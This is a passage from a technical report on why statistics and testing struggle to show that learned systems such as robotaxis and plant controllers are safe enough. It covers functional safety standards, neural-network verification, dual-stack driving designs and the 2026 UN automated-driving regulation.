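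Waymo's 271.3 million miles are thus almost exactly the distance at which a record without deaths would begin to mean something. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category, because it considers the distance too short for a significant result. Its three crashes with a serious injury or death limit the number of fatal ones to three, apart from any for which it has yet to obtain a police report. The upper bounds are:

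| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

None of these is below the national rate. The comparison is also rough, because the national figure counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways and country roads. So the record shows convincingly that Waymo's cars injure fewer people. It also makes it plausible that they kill fewer, but does not yet prove it.

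How soon Waymo could show that its cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers depends on how much safer the cars are. If their true rate is 80% below the human rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, then after about 570 million miles they would have an 87% chance of having had two or fewer fatal crashes, few enough to show the difference. Waymo added about 50 million miles between its last two reports, so it could reach that distance around the end of 2027. A small advantage takes much longer to prove. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for an improvement of 20%, which would take more than 20 years at Waymo's pace. The paper criticizes RAND's method as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes and proposes another for zero to ten fatal crashes.

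### Four years at one plant

The learned controller at ENEOS Materials had run for more than four years, and the company had attributed no problems to it. Four years is about 35,000 hours, less any time the plant was shut down. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures of 3/35,000, or roughly 9 × 10⁻⁵, per hour.

Even SIL 1, the lowest grade for a safety function in continuous operation, requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Demonstrating that from the record alone would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. The controller doesn't need a SIL, because a separate trip system protects the plant. But its record is too short to support even a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the lowest that the process industry's standard lets engineers assume for an ordinary control system.

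A fleet gathers evidence much faster than a single plant. At an average of 20 mph, Waymo's miles amount to about 13.6 million hours, nearly 400 times the plant's total. Chemical companies could pool the records of many plants, but each column has its own equipment and trained controller, so a good record on one column is weaker evidence about another than one car's record is about an identical car.

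### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Aircraft makers face a far stricter requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for the most critical systems. This limit is not excessive, since Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at that rate 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. They argue that nobody can show that complex software meets this limit until it has been in use for a very long time.

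Their central calculation is Bayesian, meaning that it treats the unknown failure rate as a matter of belief and updates that belief with evidence. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the rate and sees the software run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. The same confidence in the next billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free operation, or 114,000 years. Running many copies shortens the time needed, but even 4,000 cars driving day and night without a failure would need about 86 years to bring the 95% upper bound on the failure rate down to 10⁻⁹ per hour.

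Finding and fixing faults during testing does not close the gap either. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total testing time after the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 71. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later repair removes less of the risk and takes longer to reach. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

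They also examine evidence other than testing. Suppose a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten. If nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the eleventh also succeeds is 11/12, so the chance of failure is about 8%. Versions of a program written by independent teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a model of the system and its surroundings, and the model can be wrong, as it was for the truck whose brakes responded late. Combining all this evidence supports a stronger claim, but not by several orders of magnitude.

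The practical conclusion is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such software. British nuclear guidelines at the time applied this principle by not allowing claims of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. An independent trip serves the same purpose in a chemical plant. This is much harder to do on the road because no simple device can detect when a learned driver is about to make a mistake.

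The limit on the dependability that can be validated varies with the system and the evidence that people can collect. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

### Using what engineers knew beforehand

If observation alone is too slow, a sound argument for low risk can start from prior evidence. Bayesian calculations normally need a probability for every possible failure rate, and small, unjustified choices of these probabilities can determine the result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents conservative Bayesian inference, in which an engineer states only one belief, such as 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The method then uses whichever set of probabilities fits that belief and gives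 the worst answer.

As long as there are no deaths, the worst case is easy to describe. The other 10% of the belief goes to a car that is only just worse than a human driver. The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by

e^((p − ε)n)

where p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε is a hundredth of that. The odds double every 64 million miles, so going from 9 to 19 takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. An engineer with only 10% confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million.

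A strong prior belief can also backfire. To claim a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the engineer with 90% prior confidence that the car is nearly perfect needs about 190 million miles if nobody dies, but 3.9 billion after a single death. A nearly perfect car would almost never be in a fatal crash, so one death is strong evidence against that belief.

This method is an improvement because it makes the assumptions visible, but someone still has to justify the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning and that engineers can verify in the usual way. That would suit a plant's trip system but would help less with Waymo's trajectory checker, which the company describes as AI-based.

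### Simulation and minor events

Simulation can accumulate test miles much faster than road driving. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator with realistic traffic that was used to test Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program. About 6,000 runs gave an estimated rate of one crash every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. But the simulator gave the planner the exact position of everything around it, so the test left out perception errors. A very low crash rate from such a test would be weak evidence that a car is safe if it might fail to see a pedestrian. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 2011, arguing that when computing is cheap, the main doubt is whether the test setup is right, and no longer how much testing was done.

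Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support the claim that the cars would prevent many deaths, but they cannot reveal new kinds of crash because the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had.

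Another approach is to count less serious events, which are more frequent. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor collisions happen often enough for 6.1 million miles to detect moderate to large differences in their rate. Using them to predict deaths requires a stable ratio between minor and severe crashes, and that ratio can differ between people and machines. In the human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. For Cruise, the same method could have underestimated serious crashes, because its car made a collision much worse by moving afterwards, and a count of minor collisions would not have exposed that flaw.

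Zhao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating from disengagements, the occasions when a test driver takes over. Disengagements may become rarer because the software avoids common, harmless difficulties, even though the rare, dangerous ones remain.

### New software and new cities

All these calculations assume that the rate stays the same. But Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software, and the current version has driven only some of those miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, such as emergency braking from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the service has done so far, but the pooled record is much weaker evidence about the next release. Waymo uses a separate safety assessment to decide whether to deploy a new release.

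Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. Waymo's school-bus problem, for example, began with the August 2025 update, so the miles driven before then provide no evidence about it.

Zhao and colleagues calculate what such doubts cost. Take a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the optimistic engineer above. The company then updates the software or moves the car to another city:

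| Confidence that the car is no less safe than before | New miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At its recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need five weeks to drive 19 million miles and about ten months to drive 170 million. If the company updates the software again before then, the remaining doubt about the earlier update will persist, and there will be new doubt about the latest one.

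Waymo's injury crash rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five cities, which is some direct evidence that its driving transfers fairly well to new cities, at least those without much snow. The figures for serious injuries are less informative. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. With no serious-injury crashes over that distance, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22.

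### A good average and a broken rule

A crash rate adds up harm over all driving, much like the expected cost in reinforcement learning, so a fleet that is very careful at intersections can have a low rate despite repeating a dangerous mistake elsewhere. Suppose a fleet illegally passes three stopped school buses a week, and one such pass in 1,000 injures a child. The fleet would injure one child every six or seven years this way. At Waymo's current mileage and crash rate, its cars have about 130 injury crashes a year, so these extra injuries would not be noticeable in the total.

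The lack of injuries so far does not show that the violations are harmless. Even with no collision in the 24 violations that Austin's school district had counted, the upper bound on the risk of a collision is about 12% per violation. Better statistics would require more violations to occur.

Counting the violations themselves, as the district did, is more useful and also makes it possible to test a repair. To show that its cars pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 encounters in a row without a violation. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take nearly two years, during which the company could not change any software that might affect the result.

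## Certifying a learned component under functional safety standards

Operating records can seldom show that a failure is rare enough, so functional safety standards rely heavily on prescribed working methods, and assessors check that the engineers followed them. These methods assume that people wrote the program. Many of them cannot be applied to a neural network, or provide very little evidence when they are.

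### From requirement to test

Suppose engineers are programming the trip of the imaginary reactor. They first write the requirement that when at least two of the three thermometers read 185°C or more, the trip must command the emergency cooling valve to open within half a second. A designer produces a software design from this and a programmer codes it, noting which requirement each part serves. A colleague reviews the code. The engineers then test the modules separately, then together, and finally test the whole trip against the original requirement.

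IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the new software part of IEC 61508, keeps the sequence of specification, design, code, module testing, integration testing and validation, with separate requirements for each.

Engineers judge whether they have tested enough partly by coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. At high grades they also count the outcomes of each decision. The trip makes three comparisons, each either true or false, so engineers can test all eight combinations.

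### Why a neural network breaks these assumptions

A network that detects pedestrians has no comparable requirement, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian. Engineers use a network for that reason and train it on examples instead, but the examples do not define the right answer for cases they leave out. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, lists the lack of an advance specification first among verification problems. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023), a set of slides about the report, lists questions developers must settle, including what counts as a correct output, which range of inputs to evaluate and when verification is complete. The requirement for the reactor trip answers the first two.

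Tracing code to requirements also fails for a neural network, because the same weights help detect a child, a cyclist and a lamp post. No engineer can point to the part that implements "detect children". Reviewers can read all ten million weights, but they can't predict from them what the network will do in fog.

Full code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network and almost meaningless as evidence of safety. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and replaces negative results with zero, and the program is a short loop that repeats these steps. A single photograph can execute every line and both outcomes of the test for negative numbers, giving 100% coverage even if the network was never trained or tested on images of pedestrians.

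Finally, engineers can often limit the effects of a change to a conventional system. Raising the trip's threshold from 185°C to 186°C does not change the voting logic. But retraining a network to recognise wheelchairs may alter every weight and make it worse at recognising bicycles. ISO/IEC warns that if the network keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested.

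A trained neural network can give the same output every time for the same input, as Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*. The trouble is that nobody can predict from one input what the network will do with a slightly different one. People often say instead that neural networks, unlike conventional software, aren't deterministic, and Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) presents determinism as the assumption that machine learning breaks.

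The most critical systems are allowed about 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, while machine-learning researchers often consider 99% accuracy excellent. A detector that is 99% accurate and processes ten images a second makes 360 errors an hour. Most of these errors do no harm because the next image usually corrects them, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Estimating the failure rate from the accuracy figure seems to require knowing which errors persist.

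### ISO 26262 and the ASIL grades

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, the road-vehicle counterpart of IEC 61508. For each hazardous event, engineers score the severity of the injuries from 1 to 3, the exposure (how often the car is in such a situation) from 1 to 4, and the controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means the people involved can hardly prevent the harm. The standard combines the scores in a table, which is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

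If a car fails to brake for stationary traffic, the injuries can be fatal (severity 3), and the situation is common (exposure 4). If an attentive driver can usually brake in time (controllability 2), the total is 9, or ASIL C. A robotaxi has no driver to brake, so controllability rises to 3 and the same failure is rated ASIL D. Removing the driver makes the requirements stricter even if the software stays the same.

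According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the software part of the standard marks each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the ASIL. It does not mention neural networks. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) concludes that ISO 26262 allows AI because it never advises against it. That is consistent with the wording but not much help in practice, because a manufacturer still has to carry out the recommended methods or justify replacing them.

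ISO 26262 lets engineers divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, for example by building one to ASIL D and the other to ordinary quality standards. The stricter part must then be able to meet the safety requirement alone. A carmaker can therefore pair a learned planner that has no ASIL with a conventional monitor that has a high one, provided the monitor can prevent the hazard without the planner's help.

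### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", published in 2022, deals with performance insufficiencies, such as those behind the incident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. It also covers gaps in the specification and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The standard asks engineers to look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a weakness into a hazard. In the Cruise crash, one weakness was that the software used laser-scanner tracking to determine where an impact occurred. The triggering condition was a person so low and close that only one leg was visible. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They then try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving.

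Asking which conditions trigger hazardous behavior is the right approach for a learned component, but there may be very many of them. Suppose a car has 1,000 undiscovered triggering conditions, each encountered once every 100 million miles on average. Together they cause a hazard every 100,000 miles. A test fleet that drives a million miles will meet about ten of them, almost certainly all different, and fixing those ten lowers the rate of hazards by only 1%. If a single condition accounted for half of all hazards, the same test would almost certainly find it, and fixing it would halve the rate. A company therefore needs to know how hazards are distributed among triggering conditions, as well as how many scenarios it has fixed, to judge how much its testing has reduced the rate of hazards.

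According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. However, ISO/IEC note that an annex to ISO 21448 discusses machine learning more generally.

### IEC 61508 and its unfinished new edition

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* reports that a table of design techniques in the standard's software part marks AI as not recommended for SIL 2 and above, because AI may make it harder to achieve correctness, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a testable design.

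This line covers only AI for correcting errors, meaning software that uses AI to recover from a fault. The table has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, and even where it is "not recommended", the developer can justify an exception to the assessor. Many people read the line more broadly, as a ban on AI in safety functions. The rest of the document largely supports such a ban, because a learned safety function could hardly satisfy the requirements for specification and verification.

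The third edition of IEC 61508 is not yet in force. IEC registered the final text of the software part for approval on 1 June 2026. The vote on the general part closed on 13 November, but IEC still listed that part as in development afterward. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association says it expects the new edition in early 2027.

The new edition addresses AI software, which the previous edition did not, using classes taken from TR 5469. Under the draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the standard applies fully to "class I" AI software, and to class II only together with a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It makes no provision for class III software, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it. The 2025 draft scope of the software part, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, was unclear about whether it covered classes II and III.

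### Six usage levels and three technology classes

TR 5469 sorts AI in two ways: by what engineers use it for, and by how well existing methods can deal with the technology.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | It is in the safety-related system and can make automatic decisions |
| A2 | It is in the safety-related system but cannot make such decisions, as with some diagnostics |
| B1 | Engineers use it only during development, for a function that can decide automatically |
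| B2 | Engineers use it only during development, for a function that cannot |
| C | It is outside the safety function but may affect it indirectly |
| D | It is outside the safety function, and segregation and limits on its behaviour keep it from affecting that function |

Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing standards. For class II, they can supplement those standards with other methods to make them sufficient. For class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. The class depends more on the application than on the type of algorithm. A small network that approximates a known formula over two measured variables might be class I or II, because engineers can compare it with the formula across its whole input range. A network of the same type that interprets street scenes is much harder to classify.

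**A learned optimiser behind a conventional trip.** The controller at ENEOS Materials belongs at level D if the trip has its own sensors, logic and valves, the controller cannot disable them, and the engineers have limited how often the controller can cause a dangerous upset. The scheme then requires little of the network itself. The limit on upsets is necessary because frequent upsets can make an otherwise adequate trip inadequate, as in the imaginary reactor. Without that limit, level C seems more accurate.

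In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) claim level D for another design. Their AI system predicts how hydrogen from a leak will spread while a ship is refuelling, so that operators can act before the gas becomes flammable. An ordinary logic controller shuts the refuelling down if the concentration reaches the flammable limit, whatever the AI predicts. The design also includes a check on the incoming data and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

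Their argument for separation is convincing for the AI's own errors. But the AI and the shutdown use the same hydrogen readings, as with the imaginary reactor's shared thermometer, so one sensor that reads too low could both mislead the operators and delay the shutdown.

When a learned person detector stops a machine, the network makes the safety decision, so it is level A1 and at best class II. Suppose a camera watches the area around an industrial saw and takes ten pictures a second. Someone walking towards the blade is in view for two seconds, or 20 pictures. If the detector missed a person in 10% of pictures, independently each time, it would miss all 20 with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. But if one person in 1,000 is invisible to it throughout, perhaps because they are crouching in clothes the colour of the floor, it fails on 0.1% of approaches, and the average miss rate per picture does not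 reveal this.

How much testing the detector needs depends on how often people approach. If they approach less than once a year, a failure probability just below 1% is enough for SIL 2, and 300 realistic approaches without a miss would support it with 95% confidence. If someone approaches every hour, SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so the detector may miss at most one approach in a million. Showing this with the same confidence takes 3 million approaches without a miss, which is impractical without simulation. The 300 approaches would take a few days with volunteers, though the volunteers and lighting would have to resemble the actual workforce and site conditions. In both cases, the manufacturer must still deal with systematic errors.

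**AI used only at design time.** Engineers might have a language model write the code for the reactor trip. This is level B1 because the trip acts automatically. Nothing learned remains in the plant, and the finished program is ordinary code that engineers can read, trace and test in all eight combinations. The main danger is that engineers check less carefully because the code looks right. IEC's draft definitions for the new edition distinguish between verifying a tool's output directly and verifying it with the help of other tools. The second method can fail if one AI system writes the code and a similar one writes the tests, because both may misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way, and the faulty code will then pass every test.

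The scheme is useful mainly because it focuses attention on a component's role rather than its algorithm. However, Ladkin, a system safety specialist, questions how TR 5469 conceives of AI subsystems, using the example of adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters while running. Engineers have built such controllers for decades without calling them AI, so a boundary around "AI technology" may be in the wrong place.

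### The successors: TS 22440 and PAS 8800

TR 5469 is informative, so it sets no requirements to comply with. Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first as setting requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The second gives guidance, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, and comes from a joint group of AI and functional safety experts. The third contains examples. Comments on the committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as under development. If the new IEC 61508 appears first, its rule for class II software will depend on an unfinished document.

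Another option is to extend the existing tables. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) considers adding the development steps of a particular kind of AI to the SIL scheme, with a list of measures for each level. Assessors would find this easy to use. But the tables for conventional software reflect decades of practice, whereas Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues found no generally accepted methods for developing AI-based safety systems. A table written now would grade measures precisely even though nobody has tested how well they work.

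The car industry is further along. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and it supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it addresses insufficient outputs of the AI as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses only ISO 26262 and PAS 8800 in its case study on estimating the charge left in a battery, because the system has no complex sensors. A pedestrian detector would need ISO 21448 as well.

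A neural network has no complete specification, so under PAS 8800 developers derive safety requirements for the AI from several sources. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* lists these sources as the functions the AI must perform, the safety requirements assigned to it, a definition of its possible inputs, desired properties such as robustness, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. A pedestrian detector, for example, might have to detect anyone taller than 80 cm within 60 m at night in at least a stated share of cases. The data then become part of the evidence, and developers have to show where the data came from and that the data cover the stated inputs.

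This is an advance because an assessor can now ask for something specific. The developer must still do the hardest step, which is to argue that the test data represent real road conditions and that the required share is high enough.

### What the law and security agencies ask

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but an independent body must take part in assessing safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space, and the system's settings must not change in a hazardous way while it learns. The system must also record data on its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

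The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A person detector that keeps learning at the customer's factory clearly qualifies. It is debatable whether a detector with weights fixed after training does, because its behaviour was learned but no longer evolves. An optimiser in a plant protected by a separate trip should fall outside the category, because the optimiser performs no safety function.

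The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs independent assessment, and then requires risk management, suitable data, logs, human oversight and robustness. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties for AI in products by a year, to August 2028. They also moved machinery into the group of products to which the Act's requirements apply through each sector's own law. Road vehicles were in that group from the start, so the requirements will apply to carmakers mainly through future vehicle-approval rules. For safety components in some critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, the duties start in December 2027.

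Plant operators also have non-binding guidance from security agencies. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with partners in Australia, Britain and other countries, published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback. They strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to that network. An advisory system can easily work this way. A controller that moves valves, like the one at Yokkaichi, has to send commands back into the network, so it needs strict limits on what it can send.

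### Proving something about a network

Testing examines a network one input at a time. Formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a range, which is closer to what the standards ask for. Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the engineers need to know that the output is never positive.

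The quickest method tracks only the range of each quantity. The value 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU also lies between 0 and 1, so the difference between the two lies in [−1, 1]. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, because the method treats the two terms as independent when both depend on the same x. The first term reaches 1 only when x = 1, and then the second term is also 1.

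Splitting the range at 0.5, where the first ReLU switches on, gives the exact answer:

- for x from 0 to 0.5, f(x) = 0 − x = −x, which runs from 0 to −0.5
- for x from 0.5 to 1, f(x) = (2x − 1) − x = x − 1, which runs from −0.5 to 0

The output always lies in [−0.5, 0], so it is never positive. This covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could.

Verifying a neural network can take a long time because each neuron that can be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools avoid checking most of these individually by finding bounds that cover many cases at once and splitting only where the bounds are too loose. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to check properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. One property was that the network's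 score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Newer tools check many of these properties in seconds.

These tools can also handle image networks with millions of weights, and an annual competition for them has included a network with about 138 million. But the properties they check on such networks are much more modest. A typical one is that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel of a particular photograph changes by more than a tiny amount. Proving this rules out some deliberate attacks and some effects of sensor noise, but the guarantee does not extend to the next photograph, even if it shows the same pedestrian one step to the left.

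A verification tool needs a formula for the permitted inputs and another for the acceptable outputs. "Drive safely" cannot be specified this way, because no formula describes all images of a street with a cyclist in the rain, and whether a steering command is safe depends on the cyclist's actual position. Safety also depends on how the car and the cyclist respond to each other over many time steps.

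The prospects are better if the network receives measured quantities. A learned cruise controller, for example, might have three inputs, the gap to the car ahead and both cars' speeds. Under the earlier assumptions about safe following distance, any gap below 71 m is too short if both speeds are between 29 and 30 m/s. Engineers could use a tool to try to prove that the network brakes at 4 m/s² or more everywhere in that range, then repeat this for other speeds. Together, these proofs would show that the controller obeys a strict version of the distance rule. They would still assume that the measured gap and speeds are correct, so in a car with cameras, the network that measures them would remain unproved.

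### NVIDIA's two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

Carmakers therefore mostly avoid having to certify the learned driver. NVIDIA supplies the driving software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, which went on sale in 2025. An end-to-end neural network does the main driving. A classical stack runs alongside it, with separate modules for perception, prediction and planning that follow rules engineers can trace. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that an evaluator checks whether the network can handle the situation confidently and switches to the classical stack if it can't.

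In terms of ISO 26262, this resembles the division of a requirement between a part without a grade and a stricter one. The certificates and assessments are for different things:

| Item | Who examined it | What that covers |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's development processes | TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company | Whether its working methods meet car safety and cybersecurity standards |
| The operating system under the driving software | Designed to ASIL D, with certification by an outside body | Whether programs run correctly and without disturbing each other |
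| The driving software | TÜV Rheinland, another inspection company | An assessment against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems |
| The whole car | Euro NCAP, a consumer testing programme | Crash protection and driver assistance in standard tests, with five stars |

None of these shows that the end-to-end network drives safely by itself. An operating system built to ASIL D can reliably run a network that drives badly. The city-driving system in the CLA is level 2, so the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The driver backs up the two stacks and accounts for much of the safety argument, but a robotaxi has no driver to provide this layer. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and there is no federal standard for assessing the driving software.

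The main objection to any such design, and to safety filters, is that the guard also depends on perception. The classical stack can keep its distance only from cars it detects, and it usually detects them with neural networks. The guard's perception, rather than the planner, then becomes the part that is hard to certify. The evaluator adds another difficulty because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

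Defenders reply that the guard has an easier task. It only has to detect that something solid is in the way, which radar can often do without interpreting an image. It doesn't have to tell a pram from a shopping trolley. Using different sensors and software also makes it less likely that both stacks miss the same thing. The guard can also be more cautious, since it only has to stop the car from doing harm, not get it to its destination.

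This reply has merit, but a cautious guard can brake too often. A guard that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks will brake unnecessarily about every 28 hours of driving. That may be tolerable on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway with a lorry close behind. To brake unnecessarily only once in 1,000 hours, the guard must raise a false alarm in no more than one check in 36 million, unless it waits for several checks to agree, which delays its reaction.

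A runtime monitor also can't compensate for an arbitrarily unreliable learned driving system. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that detects when an AI component fails without an error message and then triggers a safe state. It argues that engineers can build the safety case on the monitor's diagnostic coverage, the share of failures it catches. If the driving system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, a monitor that catches 99% of these mistakes still misses one every 100,000 hours. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one safety goal violation from random hardware failures per 100 million hours. To match that figure, the monitor would have to catch 99.999% of the mistakes, including those in scenes where its own sensors are unreliable. Engineers can support such a number for a thermometer and a valve by adding up known failure rates, but for a monitor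 that has to recognise a pedestrian at night, they again need to collect test miles.

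## The 2026 UN regulation and the safety case

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a driverless car on the road long before it has driven enough miles to prove it is safe. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules in Geneva adopted the first worldwide rules for making that decision. They require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules cover cars that let the driver look away in some situations, such as on a motorway, and more highly automated vehicles such as robotaxis.

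### Two treaties and one date

The forum adopted the rules in two closely matching versions because its members belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and Britain. An authority in one country examines and approves a new type of vehicle, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. The agreement has no system of mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party should start adopting all or part of the text into its national law, and must give the forum its reasons in writing if it decides it can't.

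Regulation 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to do so. The regulation won't apply in countries that object or give notice that they are not ready. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European association of car-parts suppliers, gives late 2026 or early 2027 as the expected date for the rules, while a UN official named January 2027 in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

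GTR 26 has no such date. The June vote established it, but it binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into law.

### What the manufacturer has to show

Under the general standard, the system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" and pose no unreasonable risk. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade group, quotes several stricter rules from the January 2026 draft of GTR 26. The system's driving must not cause collisions and must comply with traffic rules. After a collision, the car must stay stopped unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian would have broken the last rule.

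Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes supports its case under the unreasonable-risk standard, which concerns an average. But a car that enters a closed lane breaks the traffic-rule requirement even if the fleet's record is good.

The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility, supervising suppliers and controlling changes, which auditors examine. An audit might have caught T2 Laboratories' habit of adjusting its recipe after unexpected heating instead of investigating the cause. But auditors of this system assess the company rather than the car, and a well-run company can still build a car that fails to recognise a patrol car's signals.

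Test evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation 185. The criterion is whether the three sources together give "reasonable coverage" of the operational design domain and its boundaries. The manufacturer must state how it measures coverage and what its target is. Under these paragraphs, a mileage total alone is insufficient. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes further than the quoted paragraphs and concludes that miles driven are not evidence, even though road testing is one of the three sources.

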